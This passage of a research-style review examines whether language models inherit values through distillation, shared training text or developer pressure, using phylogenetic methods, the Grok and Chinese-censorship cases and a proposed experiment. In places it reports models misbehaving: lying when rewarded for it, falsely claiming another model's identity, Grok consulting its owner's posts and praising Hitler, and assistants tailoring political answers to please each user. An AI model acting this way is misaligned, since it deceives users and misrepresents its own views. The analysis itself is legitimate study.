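A released model can claim another model's name without sharing its manner. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, when asked who it was with no other instructions, claimed to be Claude in four of ten runs. Three days later the claims had disappeared, probably because Moonshot had changed how it ran the model. Since a company can remove such claims so quickly, their absence also doesn't reliably show that a model copied nothing from Claude.

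The study then looked for Claude's habits of speech and behaviour in other models. In scenarios that offered a reward for lying, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced its honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" 88 percent of the time. Kimi K3 did so 11 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 never did. All three models were almost always honest, so Kimi's honesty doesn't suggest that Claude in particular was the source. The study chose the phrases by hand after seeing how Claude wrote, so the comparison is exploratory.

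Telling a model that it is Claude can change its behaviour, but the effect may not be specific to that name. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 gave uncensored answers to 17 percent of questions on restricted Chinese topics by default and to 85 percent when told that it was Claude. Telling it that its developer was in a Western country had nearly the same effect. GLM also lied much less when told that it was Claude, ChatGPT or just a helpful assistant. It seems to have learned different behaviour for different settings, and Claude's name is one of several cues that determine which behaviour it uses.

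The self-identification experiment included a more direct test of whether a model that adopts another model's name also adopts its values. It used the assistant version of Qwen3.5-397B, which called itself Claude in 40.3 percent of its answers after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0 percent after training on human answers. Qwen answered 20 questions on sensitive Chinese topics five times each, and the teachers answered the same questions. Claude and GPT-4o almost never asserted the Chinese government's position, while every fine-tuned version of Qwen did so significantly more often. For example, the version trained on Claude's answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, while Claude called its status "complex and contested".

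This was a hard case for transfer because the 1,000 training answers were about everyday matters and Alibaba has strong reasons to train Qwen's answers on China deliberately. A value that the student's developer hadn't deliberately trained might have transferred more easily, as the attitude to harm did in *Imprinting*. The result shows that a name and a value can transfer separately, but one model and one subject can't establish how often that happens.

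Neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together, but no known link of that kind ties a chatbot's name, favourite phrases or optional tool calls to its opinions. Such details can show, sometimes convincingly, that one model's text reached another, but they can't show that a value came with it.

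## Whether similarity follows descent

If models inherit their values, close relatives should agree more than distant ones. Testing this requires a family tree of models and a separate measure of their values. Developers of open models often state which model they started from, but the leading companies disclose little about their models' ancestry, so researchers have tried to infer it from what models write.

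### Building a family tree from outputs

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted a method geneticists use to compare populations. They treat each prompt as a gene and its possible continuations as alleles, the variants a gene can have. A model that continues a prompt with "the" 75 percent of the time is like a population in which 75 percent of the gene's copies are one variant.

The prompts are lines from mathematics or programming solutions, cut off after 20 to 100 characters. Each model continues each of 128 prompts 32 times. When models split text into tokens differently, the method compares only the first four characters of each continuation. Let *P*₁(*a*|*g*) be the share of the first model's continuations of prompt *g* that are *a*, and *P*₂(*a*|*g*) the same share for the second model. Their similarity is

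*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)*P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²),

where each sum runs over all prompts and continuations. *S* is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no continuation in common, and the distance between them is −ln *S*. Suppose there is one prompt, which one model continues with "the" 75 percent of the time and "a" 25 percent, while another uses each half the time. Then *S* is 0.89 and the distance is 0.11.

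An algorithm called neighbour joining turns the distances into a tree. With *n* models, it calculates

(*n* − 2)*d*(*i*, *j*) − Σ *d*(*i*, *k*) − Σ *d*(*j*, *k*)

for every pair *i* and *j*, summing over all models *k*, and joins the pair with the lowest value. These two models are close to each other and far from the rest. A branching point then replaces them, at a distance of (*d*(*i*, *k*) + *d*(*j*, *k*) − *d*(*i*, *j*)) / 2 from each remaining model *k*, and the algorithm repeats until the tree is complete.

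To check the method, Yax and colleagues used nine models descended from Mistral's, whose developers had disclosed their ancestry. They ran it on the five that had no descendants in the group, and it recovered the branching exactly. With programming prompts, it again found the right branches but misplaced the root. On a set of 156 models, it grouped most into their known families.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compared the meaning of whole answers instead of their first characters. They gave 305 models 600 prompts from six benchmarks and used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They joined each model's lists end to end and multiplied the result by a random matrix, which shortens it while roughly preserving the distances between models. Neighbour joining again produced the tree.

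The check used 83 pairs of models with a documented relationship on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and 83 random pairs. A classifier trained on four fifths of the pairs judged about 92 percent of the rest correctly, compared with 74 percent when it used PhyloLM's distances. Guessing that models from the same organisation are related was right 59 percent of the time. The test is fairly easy, because two models drawn at random from 305 are usually unrelated. The result shows that the method can detect when one model is a fine-tuned version of another, but not that it can reconstruct more distant ancestry.

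### What a tree of behaviour leaves out

A tree built from behaviour can't by itself explain why models behave alike, because it groups them by how similar their behaviour is. In PhyloLM's larger tree, Pythia, Meta's OPT and one of the Falcon models were mixed together. Separate groups had trained them, but each used its own version of Common Crawl. Training on similar human text can therefore produce the same grouping as shared descent.

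Branch lengths are also hard to interpret. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on ten mathematics problems, it moved 0.69 units from its starting point. Fine-tuning on ten thousand problems moved it only 0.80 units. Because distance responds so unevenly to training, it is a poor measure of how fast models evolve, and the long branches of Qwen and Gemma are weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' suggestion that they evolve faster than Llama.

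Copying across branches causes a more basic problem, because a tree gives each model only one parent. The Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers have two parents, the original Qwen models and R1. LLM DNA places them near other Qwen models, which hides the link to R1. Biologists have the same problem with bacteria, which pass genes between distant species. If distillation between companies is common, the true history is a network, and an algorithm that can only produce a tree will misplace some models.

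Comparing weights directly helps show whether models are similar because of shared descent. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the distance between two models' weights as an angle, from 0 for equivalent models to 1.57 radians (a right angle) for unrelated ones. By this measure, separately trained models from the same laboratory are as unrelated as models from different laboratories, although PhyloLM places those from the same laboratory closer together. If two models behave similarly but their weights are far apart, inherited weights are probably not the reason, though distillation, shared text or similar training could be.

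The weights can also lose traces of a real connection. Two Pythia models began with the same weights and trained on nearly the same text, but were 1.46 apart after 4,000 steps and 1.55 apart by the end. Meta made a small Llama model from a larger one by removing parts and then distilling at length, and Ritch's method failed to detect the link. The method also can't be used on the leading commercial models because their weights are secret.

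Behaviour identifies close relatives better than distant ones. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared the distributions of models' single-token answers. For 163 models with a known relative in the set, the most similar model belonged to the same family 59.5 percent of the time, against 18.4 percent by chance. But when the study cut its tree into 19 groups, those groups matched the model families barely better than chance. One reason is that the study had put 17 models from unrelated companies into a single "other" family. Even so, the deeper branches seem the least reliable, and those are the branches that would have to show how OpenAI's models relate to Anthropic's.

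The choice of measure matters too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared PhyloLM with a measure based on how well two models' answers compress together, corrected for their length and the characters they use. Across 30 models, the two measures' rankings of pairs correlated at only 0.10, or 0.30 after removing each model's typical distance from the others. PhyloLM's rankings from two sets of prompts correlated at 0.60. This was a hard test for PhyloLM because the models were available only as chatbots, and the first four characters of a chatbot's answer are often just a standard opening. But leading models are usually available only as chatbots.

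### Why twenty models are not twenty cases

Suppose that twenty models all lean left. This would be strong evidence that something favours the lean if each developer had arrived at it separately, but not if all twenty models had inherited it from one ancestor, because the lean would then have arisen only once. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1888 about a comparison of marriage customs across several hundred societies, some of which might have copied their customs from the same source.

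Statisticians can estimate how many independent cases a group of related ones is worth. If *n* measurements each have variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *r*, their average has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The average of *m* independent measurements has variance *σ*² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of cases:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 20 models and an average correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 20 / 10.5, or about two. Adding more models hardly raises it, because it cannot exceed 1 / *r*, which is two here.

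Correlations of about this size do occur. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.391 on average, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

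Both studies measured judgements with correct answers, and the formula is harder to apply to values. To count separate origins, *r* should include only the correlation that comes from shared history. Two companies that independently train for political balance will produce similar models, but each decision is still a separate piece of evidence. A researcher who estimates *r* from how similar the models' values are counts such agreement as inheritance, and so assumes the answer to the question.

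Comparing models in pairs doesn't solve the problem. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but each model appears in 19 of them, so one unusual model affects many comparisons. Tieman and Markou describe each pair's score as the sum of an effect for each model, with variance *σ*ₘ², and an effect specific to the pair, with variance *σ*ₚ². The average over all pairs of *M* models then has variance

4*σ*ₘ² / *M* + *σ*ₚ² / (*M*(*M* − 1) / 2).

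If the two variances are equal, the 190 pairs provide only about as much information as 15 independent pairs. Even that estimate is correct only if the twenty models have no history in common.

### Counting separate origins

Biologists and anthropologists correct for shared ancestry by locating changes on a family tree and counting the changes instead of the species or societies. In an invented example of why this matters, six models serve businesses and are cautious, and six serve hobbyists and are bold. If all twelve were independent, such a perfect match would happen by chance once in 924 times.

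Now suppose the six cautious models are fine-tuned versions of one base model, and the six bold ones are fine-tuned versions of another. Caution may have arisen only once, in the first base model, and passed to its descendants. The twelve models then provide only one independent comparison, between the two base models, and any other difference between those two would explain the caution equally well.

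Suppose instead that there are six base models, each with one cautious descendant for businesses and one bold descendant for hobbyists. Caution must then have appeared or disappeared at least six times, each time matching the type of customer. If customers had no effect on caution, the chance that the business version would be the more cautious one in all six pairs would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. A table of the twelve models would look the same in both cases, but only the second case gives substantial evidence that customers affect caution.

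For traits that vary by degree, biologists often measure how closely similarity follows descent with a number called Pagel's λ. As *Generating the Unheard* (2026) explains, λ multiplies the covariance expected between two species from the history they shared before they split. If two models shared three quarters of their history, their expected correlation is 0.75 when λ is 1, 0.375 when λ is 0.5, and zero when λ is 0. Fitting λ to measurements of models' values would show how closely those values follow the models' descent. A high λ wouldn't prove inheritance, though, because related models usually also have the same developer, written rules and raters.

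Linguists face a problem closer to comparing AI companies. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a simple correction that gives each language family its own baseline, and more detailed ones that use a tree. The standard evidence for such trees is words inherited from a common ancestor, which exist only within a family, so linking different families requires another kind of evidence. Models with separately trained weights likewise have no common ancestor except the text they learned from. Giving each company its own baseline would help explain differences within companies, but it would set aside the agreement between companies that needs explaining.

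### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected information on 1.86 million models, including which model each was made from, and compared metadata such as licence, supported languages and intended task. Related models were much more alike than random pairs, but models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than parent and child.

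Random changes would make siblings less alike than a parent and child, because two rounds of change separate siblings and only one separates a parent from its child. For siblings to be more alike, they must tend to change in the same direction. Suppose each child keeps its parent's licence 40 percent of the time and otherwise switches to the same popular alternative. A parent and child then match 40 percent of the time, but two siblings match 52 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Laufer and colleagues found several such trends, including moves from restrictive to permissive licences and from many languages to English alone.

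Convergent selection within a family would produce this pattern, although market pressure need not be the cause. About 30 percent of the derived models have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated", so some of the resemblance may come from shared upload software. Metadata also don't measure how a model behaves, but the same comparison would work for values. If models fine-tuned by different developers agreed with one another more than with their base model, inheritance from that base model couldn't be the reason, and a common pressure or a common teacher model would be more likely.

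### Shrinking distances between families

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) compared how 32 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families answered the same 10,000 benchmark questions. As in LLM DNA, another model converted the answers into lists of numbers, and the distance between two models was the average distance between their answers to the same question.

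For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, compared with about five expected by chance. Newer models tended to have a smaller average distance from models in other families. When the researchers repeated the conversion with three other models, the correlation between this distance and release date was between −0.52 and −0.55, so the trend doesn't depend on one way of measuring meaning.

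This does not show that rival companies' models are converging. Each model's average distance includes rivals of every age, and 22 of the 32 models date from 2025 or later, so newer models have more contemporaries in the comparison. If rival models were always 10 units apart when they dated from the same period and 20 when they didn't, then in a set with 5 early and 20 late rivals, an early model's average distance would be 18 and a late model's would be 12, even though contemporaries had not become more alike. The oldest model, GPT-2 from 2019, was also by far the most unusual, which makes the trend steeper. Comparing only models released at about the same time would be a better test.

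If the convergence is real, its cause is unknown. Most of the questions have correct answers, so models could grow more alike by getting more of them right. Qiao and colleagues prove that two models must behave similarly if their training targets are similar and both have learned them well. But similar targets could come from distillation, common text or similar customers, and they say their data don't identify the cause.

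The trend also does not show that values are converging, since few benchmark questions involve values. In the writing studies discussed earlier, models seemed to have become less alike in how often they take sides. Models may therefore be becoming more alike in their general answers but less alike in their political behaviour.

Qiao and colleagues also measured how well a tree fits their distances. Any four models can be divided into two pairs in three ways. Adding the distances within the pairs gives one total for each division, and on a perfect tree the two largest totals are equal. The average departure from this rule was 1.5 percent of the largest distance between any two models, though some groups of four departed by 12 percent or more. This is weak evidence of descent, because unrelated models that are all equally far apart would satisfy the rule too. GPT-2 probably also makes the departures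 look smaller by increasing the largest distance.

### Whether values follow the family

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) came closest to testing this directly. It gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas. Each had ten possible answers, which reflected the values of different world regions without naming the regions. The models' choices clustered by developer rather than by the developer's region, as one would expect if values followed descent.

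Yet every model chose the Nordic answer most often, with shares ranging from 16.1 percent for a model from the Canadian company Cohere to 30.6 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Family membership may explain why the preference is stronger in some models, but not why all the families have it. The preference may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI's o3 wrote all the answers and could have made the Nordic ones the most appealing. A developer's models share rules and raters as well as ancestry, so the clusters don't show that the values were inherited.

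Values can also change within a family. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found different value profiles in successive releases from the same family and suggests that each round of training shifts them. The topics that models choose to write about may be more stable. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), models from the same family usually chose similar ones when the prompt didn't specify a topic, although DeepSeek's models were an exception.

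No published study appears to have corrected for shared ancestry when comparing models' values. Such a study would best start with open models, because many have documented parents and researchers can measure their values with questions unrelated to those used to build the family tree. It would also have to record distillation as a second line of descent wherever developers disclose it.

Even a perfect correction for shared descent would leave very few independent cases among leading commercial models. If seven companies had developed their models entirely separately, and each model was equally likely to lean left or right, the chance of all seven leaning the same way would be 1 in 64. If undisclosed copying meant the models had only three separate origins, the chance would be 1 in 4.

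## What happens when the source or the pressure changes

There are too few independent cases among the leading companies for the resemblance between their models to show what caused it. Cases where one possible cause changed and the others stayed roughly the same are more informative. Developers have faced several new political pressures, including from an owner who wanted a less "woke" chatbot, Chinese rules on what AI may write, and an American executive order. The source has changed less often, but a few groups have trained models on text from before chatbots existed.

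### Grok and its owner

xAI's stated aims for Grok are political neutrality and maximal truth-seeking. A developer can steer a finished model with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the one for Grok 4, which allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". In 2024, Grok was not unusual among American models. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found it far from Google's Gemini but similar to the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

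In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI then instructed Grok to assume that some media information is biased. The New York Times tested the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under different system prompts that xAI had used. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, the 16 May version declined to judge whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. By 6 July, xAI was telling Grok to be "politically incorrect", and Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. Grok also praised Hitler, and xAI then withdrew the instruction for about a week.

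By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to the newspaper's text quoted by FlowingData (2025). An instruction to distrust the media evidently doesn't move every opinion in the direction its author wants.

xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So in mid-2025, pressure from Musk had changed the product on X but apparently not the values in the underlying model. Some of Grok's opinions came from outside its training. AFP confirmed that Grok 4, when asked whether to colonise Mars, looked up Musk's posts on the subject before answering.

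By 2026 the departure seems to have extended to the model itself. Bruinsma and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 through a developer interface, where xAI's instructions for X probably didn't apply, and it still differed from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. It was much more supportive of deporting dual citizens (+1.55 against an average of +0.68, on a scale from −2 to +2) and of banning burqas in public (+1.36 against +0.54). Those two results could reflect a general tendency to support whatever the prompt proposes, but its answers on gender could not. Grok opposed a third legal gender, which the others supported, and supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act far more strongly than they did. It took the conservative side both times, although this meant opposing one proposal and supporting the other.

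In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users reveal their politics through small talk and then ask for the model's view on abortion. Grok 3 adapted its answer to both liberals and conservatives, whereas Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Timoneda reports that the average position stayed the same, so comparing averages alone would miss this change between versions.

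Grok's leaning may now reach other models. xAI's model writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) cites early studies that found Grokipedia's framing to be to the right of Wikipedia's. It also cites a count in which AI systems had referenced Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. If other developers train on Grokipedia's articles, a value that one owner selected could spread to their models through copying.

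### American pressure for neutrality

The July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" applies to models that federal agencies buy. OpenAI's models wrote balanced texts much more often in summer 2026 than in November 2024, before the order. But in the same period OpenAI worked on neutrality and released several new models, and the tests switched from English to Swedish, so it's unclear how much of the rise, if any, the order caused. Although the American companies face the same legal pressure, their models still differ greatly in how often they write balanced texts.

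Developers test their own models for political neutrality. According to Timoneda, OpenAI uses about 500 prompts, written in five versions with different political slants, and grades the answers for bias, while Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94 percent on its test. These scores measure how a finished model performs. To show what neutrality training changed, a company would have to publish results for the same model with and without that training.

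Timoneda's experiment, which covered 7,500 conversations with six developers' systems, gives indirect evidence that developers' choices matter. On abortion, GPT took a position and adapted it to each user, Google's Gemma declined to take one with almost anyone, and Claude took one with 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Yet all six systems agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza. All six can therefore adapt to users, so the restraint some showed on abortion looks like a policy, though outsiders usually can't tell which step of training or deployment produced it. The result also complicates the view of GPT as the most balanced model, because a system that adapts to each user can look neutral when a test provides no information about the user.

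### Chinese law as a natural experiment

Chinese developers face a more specific pressure. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service to the public. If legal pressure maintains a model's values, Chinese models should differ from others mainly on the topics the law covers.

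Studies appear to disagree about whether models' values differ by their developers' country. Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model judge how favourable its own description was. Chinese models writing in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably, while American models writing in English described Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. This comparison varies both language and developer, but models from different regions also differed when the researchers averaged over languages. Barmettler, however, found that a developer's country did not predict its model's position on Swiss policy.

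Both findings can be right, because Chinese censors care about Hong Kong's opposition but not about a Swiss minimum wage. Commercial aims may matter too. Buyl and colleagues found that, compared with other Chinese models, Alibaba's was more favourable to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's was more favourable to figures associated with central planning. They suggest this may be because Alibaba competes internationally and Baidu at home, but they did not try to identify the causes.

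Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared sensitive and less sensitive topics. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five non-Chinese models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the others at most 2.8 percent. Some Chinese models also invented answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

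The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 questions about topics that the government allows people to discuss. General differences in ability, market or culture should have affected answers to those questions too. Each model refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored training text contributed to refusals, but this difference was smaller than the gap between Chinese and other models. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate among the Chinese models, 10 percent, and was the only one based on a version released before the rules took effect. This is consistent with legal pressure increasing refusals, but it is evidence from only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish cause.

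Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the training stage at which national loyalty appears. They had the base and assistant versions of seven small models choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft. They scored the choices in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and positive scores favour the country. On China, Alibaba's Qwen went from −0.15 as a base model, which is statistically neutral, to +2.91 as an assistant, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

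Post-training moved three of the four Chinese models towards China and all three Western models away from it. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. A shift towards the maker's side in six of seven models could easily be chance (*p* = 0.125), although a test that also used the sizes of the shifts was significant (*p* = 0.032). The base models may also have had preferences that a forced choice between two letters didn't reveal. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Still, this result suggests that Alibaba's post-training maintains Qwen's stance on China, which would explain why that stance survived fine-tuning on Claude's answers.

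Models can also reflect speech restrictions that their developers aren't subject to. Meta's Oversight Board, testing from Australia, asked ten models, most of them American, to write political criticism. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. A model can apparently apply a law it has only read about, so two models refusing the same request doesn't show that their developers answer to the same regulator.

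### What maintains a trait and where it came from

If a trait changes whenever the pressure changes, the pressure maintains it, but the trait could have originated either through copying or independently. A company might have copied its model's political balance from a rival in 2023 and kept it because customers liked it. If customers later preferred strong opinions, the company would drop the balance, just as it would if it had developed the trait on its own.

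A simple model shows how quickly pressure can erase the evidence. Let *v*₀ be a model's initial score on some value and *p* the score that the company's raters, customers and rules favour. If each round of training closes a fraction *k* of the remaining gap, the score after *n* rounds is

*v*ₙ = *p* + (1 − *k*)ⁿ(*v*₀ − *p*).

Suppose two models start 40 points apart, and only one has values copied from a rival. If both face the same pressure and *k* is one half, they will be 1.25 points apart after five rounds. It would then be almost impossible to tell from their values which one had copied, and only arbitrary details that no one had trained away could still show it.

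A trait that survives a change of pressure isn't necessarily inherited either, because the new pressure may be too weak or may not affect that trait. Without its instructions, Grok in 2025 still held views close to its rivals' because Musk's complaints had mostly changed those instructions. It could have acquired the views from human text, from its own raters or from rival chatbots. Researchers have to change what the model learns from to tell these origins apart.

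### Models that learned from different text

Osmonbekov describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, that changed a model's training text on one subject. The researchers chose Meta's Llama 2 because its training data contained almost no Chinese state media. After further training on 6,400 state-scripted news texts, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time. Human text can therefore change a model's politics without any teacher model or rater. But these texts were concentrated at the end of training, whereas in the training data for a developer's base model, such material is scattered among trillions of words.

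The simplest way to check whether the left lean was copied from chatbots is to test a model too old to have learned from them. Barmettler cites a 2022 study by Liu and others that found a left lean in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Copying from later chatbots can't explain that lean. But Barmettler also cites 2025 work by Faulborn and others in which base models started near the centre and instruction tuning moved them left. Human text may supply a weak or inconsistent lean that post-training strengthens.

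Models trained only on historical text offer a more extreme test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller one, TypewriterLM, trained on text from before 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918. The test works only if their developers used no modern model to turn them into assistants.

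| Model | Role of modern models in post-training |
|---|---|
| talkie | Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 held conversations with it that became training examples |
| TypewriterLM, 1,000 examples | Claude Opus wrote the questions, and a judge model ranked the examples, but the answers came from historical documents |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | A version of TypewriterLM wrote the questions for historical answers, and a judge model filtered the pairs |
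| Wieszcz-XIX | None, because the models only continue text |

Claude was involved in training talkie's assistant version, which spoils the test because any modern assistant's values that version showed could have come from Claude. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training inevitably gave talkie modern behaviour, and report that an earlier version responded in lists after it. Some later text also got into the pretraining data, since talkie has information about the United Nations.

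TypewriterLM comes closest to a clean test. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words, apart from a short list of function words, appeared in the historical source passage. The judge model remains a weakness, because a model can pass on a trait by selecting examples it didn't write, as Hu and colleagues showed with preference pairs. Luo and colleagues tested the model's abilities and whether it stayed within its cutoff date, but they did not test its values.

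The base models avoid the problem of post-training, and talkie has a modern twin with the same architecture and amount of computation, trained on web text. But besides containing chatbot text, the web text reflects nearly a century more of human opinion, covers a different mix of subjects and lacks the many transcription errors found in old books. If talkie lacked a modern progressive lean, that would show that the training text matters, but not whether the chatbot text was responsible. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people interacted with either talkie or GPT-5.5, points out that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date.

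The ChronoGPT series would allow a closer comparison because it has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. Measuring the same values in every version would show whether they shift after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The world and what people write online also changed in those years, so even if the shift were sudden, an experiment would be needed to confirm its cause.

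### A decisive experiment

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the text, the teacher and the raters independently. They could do this with models of a few billion parameters.

They train one base model on modern human writing from before November 2022. For a second base model, they replace a tenth of the documents with chatbot-written text on the same subjects. Both corpora have the same length and mix of topics.

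Teachers A and B are equally capable but have opposing values, like the two teachers in *Imprinting*. Each answers the same mathematics and programming problems correctly. In the condition without a teacher, people write the answers.

To vary the reward, two groups of people rate the models' answers to everyday and political requests. One group resembles the contractors developers usually hire, and the other has clearly different political views. A separate reward model learns from each group's ratings. All the reward models should start from the same base model, trained on human-written text, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from the base model they are built on.

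Two corpora, three teacher conditions and two groups of raters make 12 combinations. Post-training each combination with five random seeds would produce 60 assistants. The assistants and both base models would take the same value tests, including writing tasks, forced choices with stated downsides and decisions about harm. People who don't know which model wrote an answer would score it.

Each comparison uses many assistants. Teachers A and B each have 20, so if scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the teachers' averages has a standard error of σ√(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32σ. If σ is 6 points, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 5 or 6 points. The comparison between corpora is less reliable, because chance variation in a single pretraining run could make two base models differ. Repeating the pretraining with several seeds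 would fix this but take much more compute.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Transfer between models | Assistants move towards their teacher's values under both groups of raters, or the base model with chatbot text moves towards the chatbots' values |
| Separate selection | Assistants move towards their raters' values, whichever text and teacher they had |
| Common human text | The human-text base model already has the lean, and it persists in all 12 combinations |

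The most informative assistants are those trained on human text, without a teacher model, and rated by ordinary raters. If they lean the same way as commercial models, copying isn't necessary to produce that lean. If only assistants trained with a teacher or on chatbot text acquire it, copying becomes the best explanation. To tell whether the lean comes from selection or from the human text, the researchers would compare these assistants with their own base model and with the assistants that the other group rated.

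A mixture of causes would show up as several smaller effects. If the human-text base leaned left by 10 points, ordinary raters added 10 and a left-leaning teacher added another 5, human text and raters would each matter twice as much as the teacher. The effects might also depend on one another. If teachers A and B left their students 20 points apart under raters who liked A's values but only 3 points apart under raters who disliked them, the value would come from transfer, but its survival would depend on selection. If the gap stayed at 20 under both groups, students would be picking up the value along with mathematics and programming, without anyone having to favour it.

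How large these effects are would depend on how much chatbot text and how many teacher answers the researchers used, so they should repeat the experiment with smaller and larger amounts. To apply the results to commercial models, they would then need to know how much of a rival's output each company had trained on, which in most cases only the company could find out.
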